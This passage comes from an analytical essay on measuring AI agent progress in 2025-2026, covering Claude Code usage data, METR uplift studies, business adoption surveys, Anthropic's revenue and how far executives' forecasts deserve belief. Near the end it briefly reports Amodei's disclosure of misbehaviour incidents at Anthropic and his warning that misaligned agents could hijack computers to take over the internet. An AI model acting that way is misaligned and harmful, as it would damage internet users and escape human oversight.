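Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used usage records to measure how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

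That is nearly a doubling in a little over three months, close to the pace of METR's time horizons. But these figures measure how long the agent runs, not how long a person would take, and they fall if the agent gets faster. The increase was also smooth across model releases, so Anthropic infers that users' growing trust and product improvements contributed, as well as better models.

After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests that users had returned from holiday projects to narrower work tasks, and that newcomers had changed the mix of users, whose number doubled by mid-February. The newcomers' effect could be large. If they produced half of all turns and none of the long ones, the longest 0.1% of all turns would be the longest 0.2% of the earlier users' turns, so the length cutoff for the top 0.1% would fall even if no one had become more cautious.

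Experienced users let the agent act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong, which still takes their attention. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it, though such heavy use doesn't mean that they have stopped supervising it.

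### Work outside software

Software accounted for nearly half of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's public API, and no other area accounted for more than a few percent. Field studies of agents outside software are correspondingly scarce.

Researchers have studied AI in customer support, law, consulting and writing, and Demirer and colleagues put the usual gain at 15% to 50%. Most of those studies tested chatbots or other early tools that help a person with one task at a time. According to He and colleagues, less experienced workers gained the most in customer support and writing. These gains are weak evidence about agents, because an assistant that suggests replies to a support worker is a different product from an agent that issues refunds itself.

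Publishing has followed a pattern similar to that of the app stores: Reimers and Waldfogel found that language models tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality fell.

### Which designs can detect a change of pace

A study needs at least three comparable measurements to show that progress has sped up or slowed. METR's two trials provide at most two, and the second is biased.

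The study of the company with the target has 28 months of data, but it can't separate the effect of better models from that of more practice. The researchers looked for jumps in output after three model releases. They found an equally large jump when they pretended that another model had come out in August 2025, a month without a launch. Output was rising so steeply throughout the company that almost any date would have seemed to mark a jump.

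Demirer and colleagues found that the effects of the tools followed major model launches. They studied three generations of tools. Autocomplete multiplied commits by 1.4, agents working alongside the developer by a further 1.7, and agents working alone by a further 1.2. The last factor is the smallest, but it isn't evidence of a slowdown, because the generations overlapped in time and each factor measures what a tool adds for people who already have the earlier ones.

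METR piloted a design better suited to the question, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Everyone used AI and worked on the same task, so no one had to give up AI and no one could choose what to submit. METR randomly assigned each person to work with either Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, or Claude Fable 5, released in June. Each person had eight hours of active working time to make a program for training AI models run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

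The releases span most of the four months Zuckerberg complained about, so the pilot is evidence against a halt that spring. But it covers only one task, whose result a computer can measure, and METR labels such notes unpolished. The 1.8 figure may also overstate the difference in quality between the agents. If people with Opus 4.6 made most of their progress early and little in the last few hours, a slightly better agent could save them half the day.

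A single comparison can't show whether progress was accelerating, but repeating the pilot with later models would. If a model released four months after Fable 5 brought another 1.8-fold speed-up, progress on this task would be steady. A clearly smaller speed-up would be direct evidence of a slowdown.

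## Business surveys, adoption and revenue

Few businesses run controlled tests of their agents, so most evidence about agents in the wider economy comes from surveys of managers and the financial accounts of companies that sell AI. These sources seemed to conflict in 2026, when Anthropic's revenue multiplied but the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on profit did not rise.

### Using AI, scaling agents and leaving them alone

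A plumbing firm uses AI if one employee asks a chatbot to rewrite an email. A bank is scaling agents if they process invoices throughout a department, even if a clerk approves every payment. The bank relies on agents to work unattended only if payments go out without the clerk's approval.

*The state of AI in 2026*, a report for the consultancy McKinsey by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), is based on answers from 1,719 people in 97 countries. Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share was unchanged at 22%.

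Even at the large organisations, scaling may involve only a small part of the business. At most 12% of all respondents reported scaling agents in any single function, such as IT or marketing. The question also doesn't cover how closely people supervise the agents.

A survey of American small businesses comes closer to measuring unattended use. MH&L News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports that, of the half who use AI, 64% use it mainly for personal productivity, such as drafting and summarising, and 6% to automate workflows with minimal human involvement. The 6% are about 3% of all small-business workers, and some of them may be using simple automation rather than agents.

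Estimates of AI adoption depend as much on which businesses are sampled as on the question asked. Ramp, a financial technology firm, counts a business as an adopter if it paid for an AI product during the month. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes Ramp's latest result as "more than half of all businesses", but Ramp's data cover only payments by its own customers. Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026* that the data also omit free tools and don't show whether anyone uses a product that the business has paid for.

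The US Census Bureau's survey, which asks businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks, is the most representative. Its sample of about 1.2 million businesses is split into six groups, each of which answers every 12 weeks, according to the bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026).

| What counts | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regular use of AI in at least one function | McKinsey's respondents, May to June 2026 | nearly 90% |
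| A payment for an AI product that month | Ramp's customers, September 2026 | 55.9% |
| Scaling agents in at least one function | McKinsey's respondents at large organisations | 40% |
| Use of AI in any function in the past two weeks | US businesses with employees, to 4 October 2026 | 24.6% |
| Scaling agents in at least one function | McKinsey's respondents at smaller organisations | 22% |
| Mainly automating workflows with minimal human involvement | US small-business workers who use AI | 6% |

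Counting firms also gives small firms the same weight as large ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of the Census data, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but those firms employed 32% of workers. Most adopters were light users, with 57% using AI in three or fewer functions.

### How a changed question creates a trend

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". Ramp argues in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* that a software company would struggle to answer this question, and that it left out finance, sales and customer service. On 17 November, the Bureau began asking about AI in "any of its business functions".

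Measured AI adoption nearly doubled when the survey question changed. Figures from the Federal Reserve (2026) imply a rate of about 9.6% just before the change, and the first survey with the new question gave 17.3%. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) shows that the share among firms with at least 250 employees rose from around 12% in September 2025 to around 30% in February 2026. Most of the jump came from the new wording, so joining the two series would give a false impression of a boom that winter.

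Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* had earlier drawn the opposite conclusion from the old Census question, taking a fall in the figures as a sign that demand was weak. Its other evidence included a survey in which the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46% in June 2025 to 37% in September, and Ramp's series, which had levelled off after reaching 40%. Ramp's figure has since risen to 55.9%.

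The new Census series has also risen, from 19.8% in early May 2026 (Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026) to 24.6% in early October (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*).

| Period | Rise | Rise per month |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-November 2025 to 3 May 2026 | 2.5 points | 0.45 points |
| 3 May to 4 October 2026 | 4.8 points | 0.95 points |

Adoption seems to have sped up over the summer, but the evidence is thin. If the May reading was one point too low, the monthly rates would be about 0.6 and 0.75. The series counts chatbots and other AI as well as agents.

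The series broke again at the next reading, in October, when the survey replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence or SI" and added a note that this was formerly called AI, because President Trump had ordered federal agencies to change the term. The share answering "yes" fell to 24.2%, while "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Among businesses that answered either yes or no, the share saying yes rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. Adoption therefore fell that fortnight if the "do not know" answers are included and rose if they are excluded. Nobody has shown that the new name confused respondents.

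### Little sign of AI in profits

McKinsey also asks whether AI has contributed to an organisation's earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT), a measure of operating profit. In 2026, 37% of respondents said it had, about the same as the previous year's 39% (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025).

The 37% figure counts organisations with any gain at all, so it could stay flat while the gains grew. A company that attributed 1% of its profit to AI last year and 4% this year would be counted both times. But the share that reported "significant" value from AI and attributed at least 5% of EBIT to it was also flat, at about 6%. Gains could still have grown at organisations that stayed below that level or were already above it.

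A small gain in profit from agents would be easy to miss. Suppose a company makes an annual profit of $200 million and spends $3 million on agents that save $5 million worth of staff time. If it turns all of that time into lower costs or more sales, its profit rises by 1%, which might be less than it normally changes from year to year. If employees spend the time on work that does neither, its profit falls by $3 million. In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, which could be true in either case.

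Executives in other surveys also see little effect. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). Although 69% of firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. An October revision covers nearly 9,000 executives in seven countries and puts use at 78%, according to 24 Chasa's *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026). The executives thought AI had raised annual productivity growth by only 0.2%. The added countries may account for some of the increase in use, as the new question did in the Census survey.

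Neither survey provides much evidence about the agents of late 2026. One covers three years, and for most of that time agents could do very little. McKinsey's survey is more recent, but it closed on 8 June, a day before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.

Companies, like Zuckerberg, have seen less change from AI than they forecast. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In 2026, only 14% said it had, but 39% expected a reduction in the year ahead. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed likewise expected productivity to rise by 1.4% over the next three years, after almost no growth in the last three. In *High hopes*, Klement (2026) calls the results a Rorschach test because optimists will look at the forecasts and sceptics at the record.

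### Cancelled and restricted projects

In June 2025 Gartner, a research and advisory firm, forecast that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. That date is more than a year away, and the evidence so far is more about companies limiting their agents than abandoning them.

About 20% of McKinsey's respondents said that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI, and about 10% said that costs had limited its use of agents. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* also reports that some organisations have pulled back because of usage charges. On risk, Stathopoulos and Smith (2026), in *This Week in AI*, describe businesses that are expanding what agents can do while restricting where they may act. In one prominent case,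 Meta retreated from its plan to replace staff with agents.

None of this evidence gives a cancellation rate. Gartner's prediction could also come true without agents having failed. A company that starts ten projects, drops four and expands six has a cancellation rate of 40%, and McKinsey would count it as scaling agents. When pilots cost little, it makes sense to try many and drop the ones that don't work.

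The reasons projects ended would be more informative than the number that ended. A company may drop an agent because it kept paying the wrong supplier, but it may also drop one that worked because there was no budget after the project's sponsor left, which is evidence about the company rather than about agents.

### What the AI companies earn

AI companies usually announce their revenue as a run rate, which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's run rate was $2 billion at the end of March 2025 and $3 billion two months later, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează* (2025). Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) puts it at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in late May 2026. OpenAI, which sold more to consumers, forecast in 2025 that its revenue for the year would exceed $12 billion, up from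 $3.7 billion in 2024.

A run rate can mislead when revenue is growing fast. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion, but its revenue for the year was about half that. The prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 gives actual revenue. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) lists the figures as $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Auditors check the annual figures in such filings, but usually not the part-year figures.

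Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) gives a separate figure for the second quarter, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* cites a Bloomberg figure for the third.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Increase on previous quarter | Percentage increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | | |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $6.8 billion | 145% |
| Third | $16.8 billion | $5.2 billion | 45% |

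Revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, in dollars as well as in percentages, though 45% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. The timing makes it hard to use revenue as a measure of progress in agents, because revenue grew fastest in the second quarter, most of which fell within the four months that disappointed Zuckerberg, and growth slowed in the summer, when Amodei saw AI advancing "drastically faster".

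Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown in Anthropic's growth largely to competition. Users disliked several of Anthropic's models, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and Anthropic's data retention rules put some customers off Fable. Some people also claim that usage dips in summer. Each of these could slow Anthropic's growth even if agents in general were improving as fast as before.

### How much of the revenue comes from agents

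Anthropic's 2025 revenue consisted of about $3.8 billion from customers who pay by usage and $789 million from subscriptions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Either part can include revenue from agents, so the split doesn't show whether progress in agents has slowed.

vc.ru's *Anthropic заявила о прогнозируемой годовой выручке в $1 млрд от Claude Code* (2025) reports that Claude Code's revenue run rate had passed $1 billion by early December 2025, half a year after its launch. That was roughly a ninth of Anthropic's total run rate at the end of that month. The investment-data firm PitchBook (2026) later put Claude Code's run rate at $2.5 billion. Without a date for that figure, Claude Code's share of the total could be anywhere from 28%, based on Anthropic's run rate in December 2025, to 5%, based on its run rate in May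 2026.

Claude Code's share of Anthropic's revenue is also only a minimum for the share that comes from agents. Other companies build coding agents on Anthropic's models and pay by use, and their payments don't count as Claude Code revenue. Agents probably account for much more of Anthropic's revenue than Claude Code does, but these figures don't measure how much more.

### What spending proves

Usage-based revenue is better evidence than survey answers that customers are actually running the models, because customers who don't use them pay nothing. Kahawatungu reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Curiosity might explain a customer's first bill, but it is unlikely to explain that much growth. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900.

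Repeat spending does not prove that agents work well. If each attempt at a job costs $2, an agent that needs three attempts earns its seller three times as much as one that succeeds on the first. A company may also keep paying because its competitors do, or because its managers expect the next model to justify the expense.

Another problem is concentration, since Anthropic's five largest customers supply about a quarter of its revenue. If a large customer is a startup that resells AI at a loss, its payments show that its investors are hopeful but don't show whether the end customers got their money's worth.

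Two other objections are weaker than they look. The first is that Anthropic inflates its revenue by including the fees that cloud companies keep from sales through their marketplaces. Leaving out these fees, roughly $351 million in 2025, would lower that year's revenue by about 8%. The second is that investors subsidise the price. This was a serious worry in 2025, when Anthropic had an operating loss of $8.06 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash* (2026). But in the second quarter of 2026 it made an operating profit of $974 million, and customers were buying more than ever.

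### Weak agents or slow firms

The simplest explanation for fast revenue growth and flat profits is that agents are useful but not yet good enough. They save an occasional hour, but people lose that time checking the results. OpenAI's records support this. In October, agents working alone still failed at more than half of the tasks that take two to four hours. Slow adoption can't explain those failures, because OpenAI's researchers know how to use agents and have every reason to.

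The alternative is that agents already work well enough and firms need years to reorganise around them. The usual precedent is electricity, whose history 24 Chasa recounts, drawing on the work of the economist Paul David. Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old layout. Productivity jumped only in the 1920s, about four decades after electrification began, when they redesigned their factories.

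McKinsey favours the second explanation. Tara Balakrishnan, who worked on its survey, writes that the limiting factor is increasingly "the organization's ability to absorb change". McKinsey earns money by helping organisations change, but its data do show a strong association between redesigning workflows and high performance. Nearly three-quarters of the 92 respondents in the top 6%, whom it calls high performers, said their organisation had fundamentally redesigned its workflows around AI, compared with a quarter of the other 1,429.

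The same numbers imply that about 68 high performers and 357 other organisations had redesigned their workflows. Roughly 16% of the organisations that redesigned were therefore high performers, compared with about 2% of those that didn't. Still, about five in six of the organisations that redesigned haven't seen large gains. Some may have started too recently, and others may have reorganised around agents that couldn't do the job. Successful firms may also find it easier to pay for a redesign, which could help explain why high performers are more common among organisations that redesigned.

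The comparison with electricity also has a weakness, because an electric motor ran reliably from the day it was installed and its owner only had to work out where to put it. If a manager reorganises a department around an agent that fails one time in five, those failures become part of the department's work. So both explanations can be true, with firms waiting to reorganise until agents are dependable enough to make it worthwhile. In that case, profits could stay flat through years of steady improvement in agents and then rise quickly.

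### Data that would separate the two explanations

The explanations predict different results when only one thing changes.

| Observation | If agents are the obstacle | If organisation is the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A better model in an unchanged workflow | Profits or output rise soon | Little changes |
| A redesigned workflow with the same model | Little changes | Profits or output rise, perhaps after a delay |
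| People who review agents' work | Find serious errors often | Seldom find any, but must still approve everything |
| New firms built around agents | Do little better than old ones | Pull well ahead of old ones |

Review records would be the easiest of these to collect, since many companies already log who approved what and whether they changed it. New firms are a less reliable test, because their founders may be more talented or more reckless than the average manager.

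The Census Bureau has begun to collect some of the missing data. Its recent supplement asks about training, changes to workflows and reasons for not using AI, and in September 2026 it sought comments on further questions about AI's economic effects, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026). The most useful survey would follow the same firms before and after they reorganise. McKinsey has 552 respondents who answered in both 2025 and 2026, but if 6% of them were high performers, there would be only about 33. The Census Bureau's sample is large enough, but each business stays in it for only a year, which is too short to observe a reorganisation that takes several years.

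## How much weight an executive's statement deserves

Most outside tests cover only released models, and business surveys describe the agents of months ago. Chief executives see unreleased models, internal records and this month's sales, so their statements could fill some of the gaps. They also stand to gain or lose money according to what the public believes about AI. Five questions help to decide how much a statement should count:

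1. What can the speaker see that outsiders cannot?
2. What does the speaker gain by saying it?
3. Which systems and which period does it cover?
4. What would prove it wrong?
5. How did the speaker's earlier predictions turn out?

### How far a statement should move a belief

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that agents are improving fast, and a chief executive then announces that they are. How much the listener should learn from this depends on how much likelier the announcement is if it is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

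P = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Here p is the probability, before hearing the executive, that the statement is true, a is the probability that the executive would make it if it were true, and b is the probability that the executive would make it if it were false. The figures in this example are illustrative.

| Statement | Chance if true | Chance if false | Belief in it, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
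| "Progress is fast" | 95% | 85% | 53% |
| "Progress is slow" | 30% | 5% | 86% |

The first statement is very weak evidence because the executive would probably make it whether or not it was true. The second is much stronger evidence because the executive is six times as likely to make it if it is true than if it is false. Even so, a listener who had good reasons to think slow progress was only 10% likely should raise that estimate to 40%, not to the 86% that would be right for someone who started at 50%.

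An executive's motive to exaggerate weakens his claim that progress is fast, but the claim is still slight evidence for it. Suppose he would make the claim 95% of the time if progress were fast and 85% of the time if it weren't. A reader who thought fast progress was 50% likely should raise that to 53% after hearing the claim, or lower it to 25% if the executive says nothing.

Agreement among executives is weaker evidence than it might appear. Five such claims would raise confidence from 50% to 64% if the executives were independent, but they read one another's essays and need the same investors.

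The 86% applies only to what the speaker was describing. Suppose an executive admits that his company has gained less from agents than planned, and a listener wants to know whether progress in agents has slowed across the industry. A company can fall behind its plan for many reasons, so perhaps an industry slowdown is 55% likely if the company is behind and 45% likely if it isn't. If the admission makes the listener 86% sure that the company is behind, the probability of an industry slowdown rises from 50% to only 54%.

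### Checking the words

The press often states a prediction more strongly than the executive did. In the March 2025 transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei says AI "may" be writing essentially all code in twelve months. Fortune (2025) quoted him correctly, but its photo caption presented the prediction as a certainty.

At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said "I don't know, we might be six to 12 months away" from models doing "most, maybe all" of software engineers' work from start to finish, according to the World Economic Forum's speech-recognition transcript. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reported him as saying that models "would replace the work of all software developers within a year". Checking whether Kahn's version came true would test a prediction Amodei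 didn't make.

The press also exaggerated Zuckerberg's July remark, but made it sound more pessimistic. Dunham (2026), in *'He'd already lost before he started'*, quotes the remark accurately but under a subheading with the claim that progress "has stalled", meaning that it has stopped.

Huang's "year of AI agents" is harder to trace. *NVIDIA CEO Jenson Huang's Vision for Agentic AI In 2025* (Mitchell, 2024) attributes the phrase to a speech in Japan in November 2024, but it does not appear in NVIDIA's own account of the event, *'Every Industry, Every Company, Every Country Must Produce a New Industrial Revolution'*. Both accounts include the more specific claim that agents would do half of the work for everyone.

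### How earlier predictions turned out

| Speaker and date | Prediction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, November 2024 | 2025 will be the "year of AI agents" | End of 2025 | Too vague to score |
| Altman, January 2025 | Agents may join the workforce in 2025 and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | First part right, second part mostly wrong |
| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | AI will probably be able to act as a mid-level engineer in 2025 | End of 2025 | Missed |
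| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI may write essentially all code in twelve months | March 2026 | Probably hadn't happened, but "may" protects it |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Models might do most or all of software engineers' work in six to 12 months | January 2027 | Not yet due |

Huang's phrase fits how widely companies sold agents in 2025, but not how dependable the agents were. His claim about half of everyone's work had no clear date, but as a forecast for 2025 it would have been badly wrong, because nearly all the executives in the later international survey saw no effect of AI on productivity over three years.

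Altman wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 and "materially change the output of companies" (quoted in Goldman, 2025, *From OpenAI to Nvidia, researchers agree*). People were using agents at work by December, when Claude Code's revenue was running at $1 billion a year, and a few software companies were producing much more code. But most firms saw no material change. In August, Sherwin Wu, an engineering head at Altman's own company, said that agents hadn't "really lived up to their promise" and that his daily work didn't feel very different with them.

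Zuckerberg told the podcaster Joe Rogan that "probably in 2025" Meta and other companies would have an AI that could "effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer", according to Fortune (2025). Agents could write plenty of code by then, but Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had an 80% time horizon of only 27 minutes on METR's original tasks. In March 2026 OpenAI's agents completed just 13% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, far less than a mid-level engineer would be expected to complete.

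### Amodei and the 90%

Amodei's March 2025 prediction is the easiest of these to score because it has a number and a date, but he did not say whose code he meant. If he meant all the world's code, the prediction failed by a wide margin. In January 2026, Daniotti and colleagues published an estimate that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States.

*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, assessed the prediction on the more generous reading, that it referred to Anthropic's code. The post put AI's share of the company's merged code at about 50% seven months after the prediction, though a minority of teams had reached 90%. Counting scripts that people run once and discard would have brought the overall share closer to 90%, but people don't usually count those when they say how much code an engineer has written.

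By then Amodei was saying that the prediction had come true. He told Marc Benioff, chief executive of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with, and journalists mostly repeated that answer. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said "on many teams" but "not uniformly".

In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code was AI-generated, Fortune (2026) reported. If so, AI's share reached 90% within about ten months of the prediction. But in June Anthropic reported that AI's share of merged code in May was more than 80%. A company that had reached nearly 100% in January would be unlikely to describe its May share as more than 80%. The two figures may count different things, or Cherny may have generalised from the people around him.

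Redwood Research's post recommends trusting specific figures in Anthropic's formal documents over its leaders' remarks in conversation, because more people check the documents. This is good advice for other companies too. But a precise document can still mislead by omission, as METR found when it compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report.

Amodei's one missed prediction is a reason to trust his dates somewhat less, but not to ignore them. The post's author reads Amodei's words as giving the prediction about a 65% chance of coming true within six months, which leaves 35% for a miss. A sceptic who had given a miss 75% would have put a little over twice as much probability on what happened. The author was less worried about the miss than about Amodei not clearly admitting it.

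The length of the delay can also be used to adjust later predictions. The middle of Amodei's range was 4.5 months, but reaching 90% took about ten months if Cherny was right and more than 14 if the official share was still below 90% in May. That is two to three times as long, or more. Stretching the Davos prediction by a factor of two to three gives a window from January 2027 to January 2029. One earlier prediction is weak evidence for such a correction, but making it is better than accepting the original dates. OpenAI's agents were also still failing at most half-day tasks in October, which suggests a later date too.

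Amodei's longer forecasts cannot be scored yet. In March 2025 he said he was 70% to 80% confident that within two to perhaps four years (March 2027 to March 2029), models would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do any remote work. Attaching a probability is good practice, though a single outcome would be only weak evidence of whether that probability was right.

He has assessed his own record more favourably. In an interview with Patel, he said the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two". If the time horizon doubles every four months, a forecast that is off by one year is wrong by a factor of eight, and one that is off by two years is wrong by a factor of 64.

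### What the speakers gain

Companies that sell AI benefit when investors think it is advancing quickly. Anthropic was preparing a share sale when Amodei wrote his September essay, and The Wall Street Journal reported that the company wanted a valuation of $2 trillion (Infobae, 2026, *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció*). Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion in its latest funding round, Outlook India reports. Nvidia sells the chips that agents run on, so its revenue grows with what other companies expect from agents as well as with what they achieve. Huang called agents "a multi-trillion-dollar opportunity" at a trade show in January 2025 (Nusca, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says AI agents are ‘a multi-trillion-dollar opportunity’*).

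Zuckerberg had an obvious reason to promise something valuable from AI, because he had to justify Meta's spending. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta's capital expenditure was $39.2 billion in 2024 and that in January 2025 he announced up to $65 billion of investment for that year. By the year of the town hall, that upper limit had more than doubled. When he told investors in January 2025 that Meta would build an agent with the abilities of "a good mid-level engineer", the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model so cheap that one analyst said Meta's spending might look "bloated, not visionary".

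An executive who has cut staff has a motive to reassure investors by saying agents will do the work, but also a motive to play that down for employees and the public, who may be angry. In July 2026 Meta employees sued the company, alleging that it had used AI in its layoffs and that the cuts fell disproportionately on people on medical or family leave. A week later Zuckerberg posted a video with the message that Meta was "betting on people", according to *‘Call us whatever the hell you want’* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

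Altman and Amodei softened their claims about job losses in the same period, as both their companies prepared to sell shares. Altman said he was "delighted" to have been wrong about how many entry-level office jobs AI would have eliminated by then. Saying so did him little harm when voters and customers were worried about their jobs, even though it looks like an admission against interest. His revised view may also be right. The 86% in the Bayesian example depends on the admission harming the speaker, and a popular admission is much weaker evidence.

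Companies sometimes have a motive to understate progress. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was "not yet" twofold. This was accurate, but it was also the wording less likely to start an argument about whether the company had crossed its own safety threshold.

Amodei also has an interest in regulation. He says Anthropic's advocacy has drawn accusations of hype and "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes rules to suit itself. A leading company loses less ground under rules that slow every developer than by slowing down alone. In September, Infobae observed that he committed Anthropic to only one step on its own, admitting outside evaluators, and that any slowdown depended on other companies and governments, including an exemption from competition law. Anthropic later decided to delay its next model for security reasons, which weakens the charge that he was only talking.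 The delay shows that he takes the danger seriously, but it doesn't show that AI sped up in the summer.

Sceptics have financial interests too. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said at Davos that language models would never reach humanlike intelligence. Two months earlier he had left Meta to found a company that takes a different approach, as Kahn reports. His arguments may still be right, but his company will raise money more easily if investors believe them.

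### When insiders were right first

Readers who discount interested speakers too heavily can miss accurate forecasts. Amodei recalls that in 2019 and 2020, when training a model cost $1,000 to $10,000, he and a group at OpenAI noticed that models improved steadily with more computing power and data. They forecast that the trend would hold when models cost $100 million or more, and that within five years models would help people write code and would earn billions of dollars. Many people inside and outside OpenAI doubted it, but Anthropic alone earned $4.59 billion in 2025.

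Anyone who dismissed the group because its members worked for an AI company would have missed one of the field's most important forecasts. The group's members knew more than outsiders because they had run the experiments.

In a more recent case, Anthropic privately estimated a near-doubling in August 2026, and METR did not publish a similar figure until November. But METR relied largely on Anthropic's data, so the two figures are less independent than they look.

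These examples have limits. Amodei's account of 2019 is his own recollection, and he gives no dated document to check it against. Founders who backed the wrong trend in 2019 are rarely invited to lecture on the future of AI, so the surviving leaders look like better forecasters than their profession as a whole. Leaders can also be right about what will happen but wrong about when. Amodei correctly predicted that AI would write most of Anthropic's code, but he expected it too early.

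Interests don't fully determine what people say either. Hassabis has as much reason as Amodei to promise rapid progress, but at Davos he gave only a 50% chance that AI would match all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. He thought that one or two ingredients might still be missing and that progress would be slower where checking a result takes a physical experiment. Wu's complaint about agents in 2025 came from a manager at a company that sold them.

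### Zuckerberg's statement in July

Zuckerberg was probably describing Meta's own gains from agents, which he was well placed to judge. He knew little more about the whole industry than any large customer did.

He had mostly reasons to sound optimistic, since he had spent heavily and laid off thousands of people on the expectation that agents would help, so his admission is worth taking seriously. But it also gave employees an explanation for a painful reorganisation that had brought few benefits, and it put part of the blame on the technology rather than on his own planning. If, again for illustration, an executive in that position would make such an admission 15% of the time when it was false, instead of 5%, it would raise a 50% belief to only 67%, instead of 86%.

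It would also be hard to prove him wrong, because Meta hasn't published the forecast that agents failed to meet. His other forecast, of more significant benefits within three to six months, doesn't quantify them.

His record also affects how to interpret the disappointment, because someone who expected an AI mid-level engineer in 2025 probably expected too much of 2026 as well. Forecasts of adoption can also be too high even when growth is fast. Dunham reports that Sapient Insights Group, which surveys human-resources departments, found that 4% of organisations had full HR agents last year and expected that share to double or triple this year. Its early data suggest 8% or 9%, which looked disappointing even though adoption had roughly doubled.

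His statement is therefore fairly good evidence that Meta gained less from agents than it had planned, but very weak evidence of how fast the industry's agents improved that spring.

### Amodei's statement in September

Amodei had much more relevant evidence for a claim about frontier AI because he could see Anthropic's internal models and research records. When he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, he could have been describing an acceleration that no outside test could yet detect.

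His motives are mixed, since the claim could help a share sale and strengthened his case for pacing. In the same essay he disclosed that incidents "similar, though less serious" than the attack on Hugging Face had occurred at Anthropic, partly because of faults in how it trained its models. Sellers don't usually volunteer such information, but the disclosure supports his claims about danger more than his claims about pace.

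The claim deserves some weight because it was new. In June Amodei had described a long-running trend, without saying that it had steepened. A change in his account may reflect a change in what he sees, whereas repeating that progress is fast would have revealed little. If he would have announced a speed-up 60% of the time when there was one and 30% of the time when there wasn't, his statement would raise the probability of a speed-up from 50% to 67%. Those figures are also illustrative, and the 30% could be too low, because the Hugging Face attack and the coming share sale gave him new reasons to speak.

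The claim is weakest in its wording. "AI" could mean Anthropic's models or everyone's, and without a figure for "drastically faster", almost no result would prove the claim wrong. The same essay warns that within six to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a more capable and equally misaligned group of agents could take over the internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Although this warning has a date, it describes only what such agents could do, so if no botnet appears, the warning may have been wrong or the safeguards may have worked.

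His record suggests he is more reliable about the direction of change than about its timing. METR's inspection supports his claim about direction, but not the summer date. Anthropic could make the date testable by publishing its internal models' scores and the date each model finished training, covering a period from well before June until well after September.
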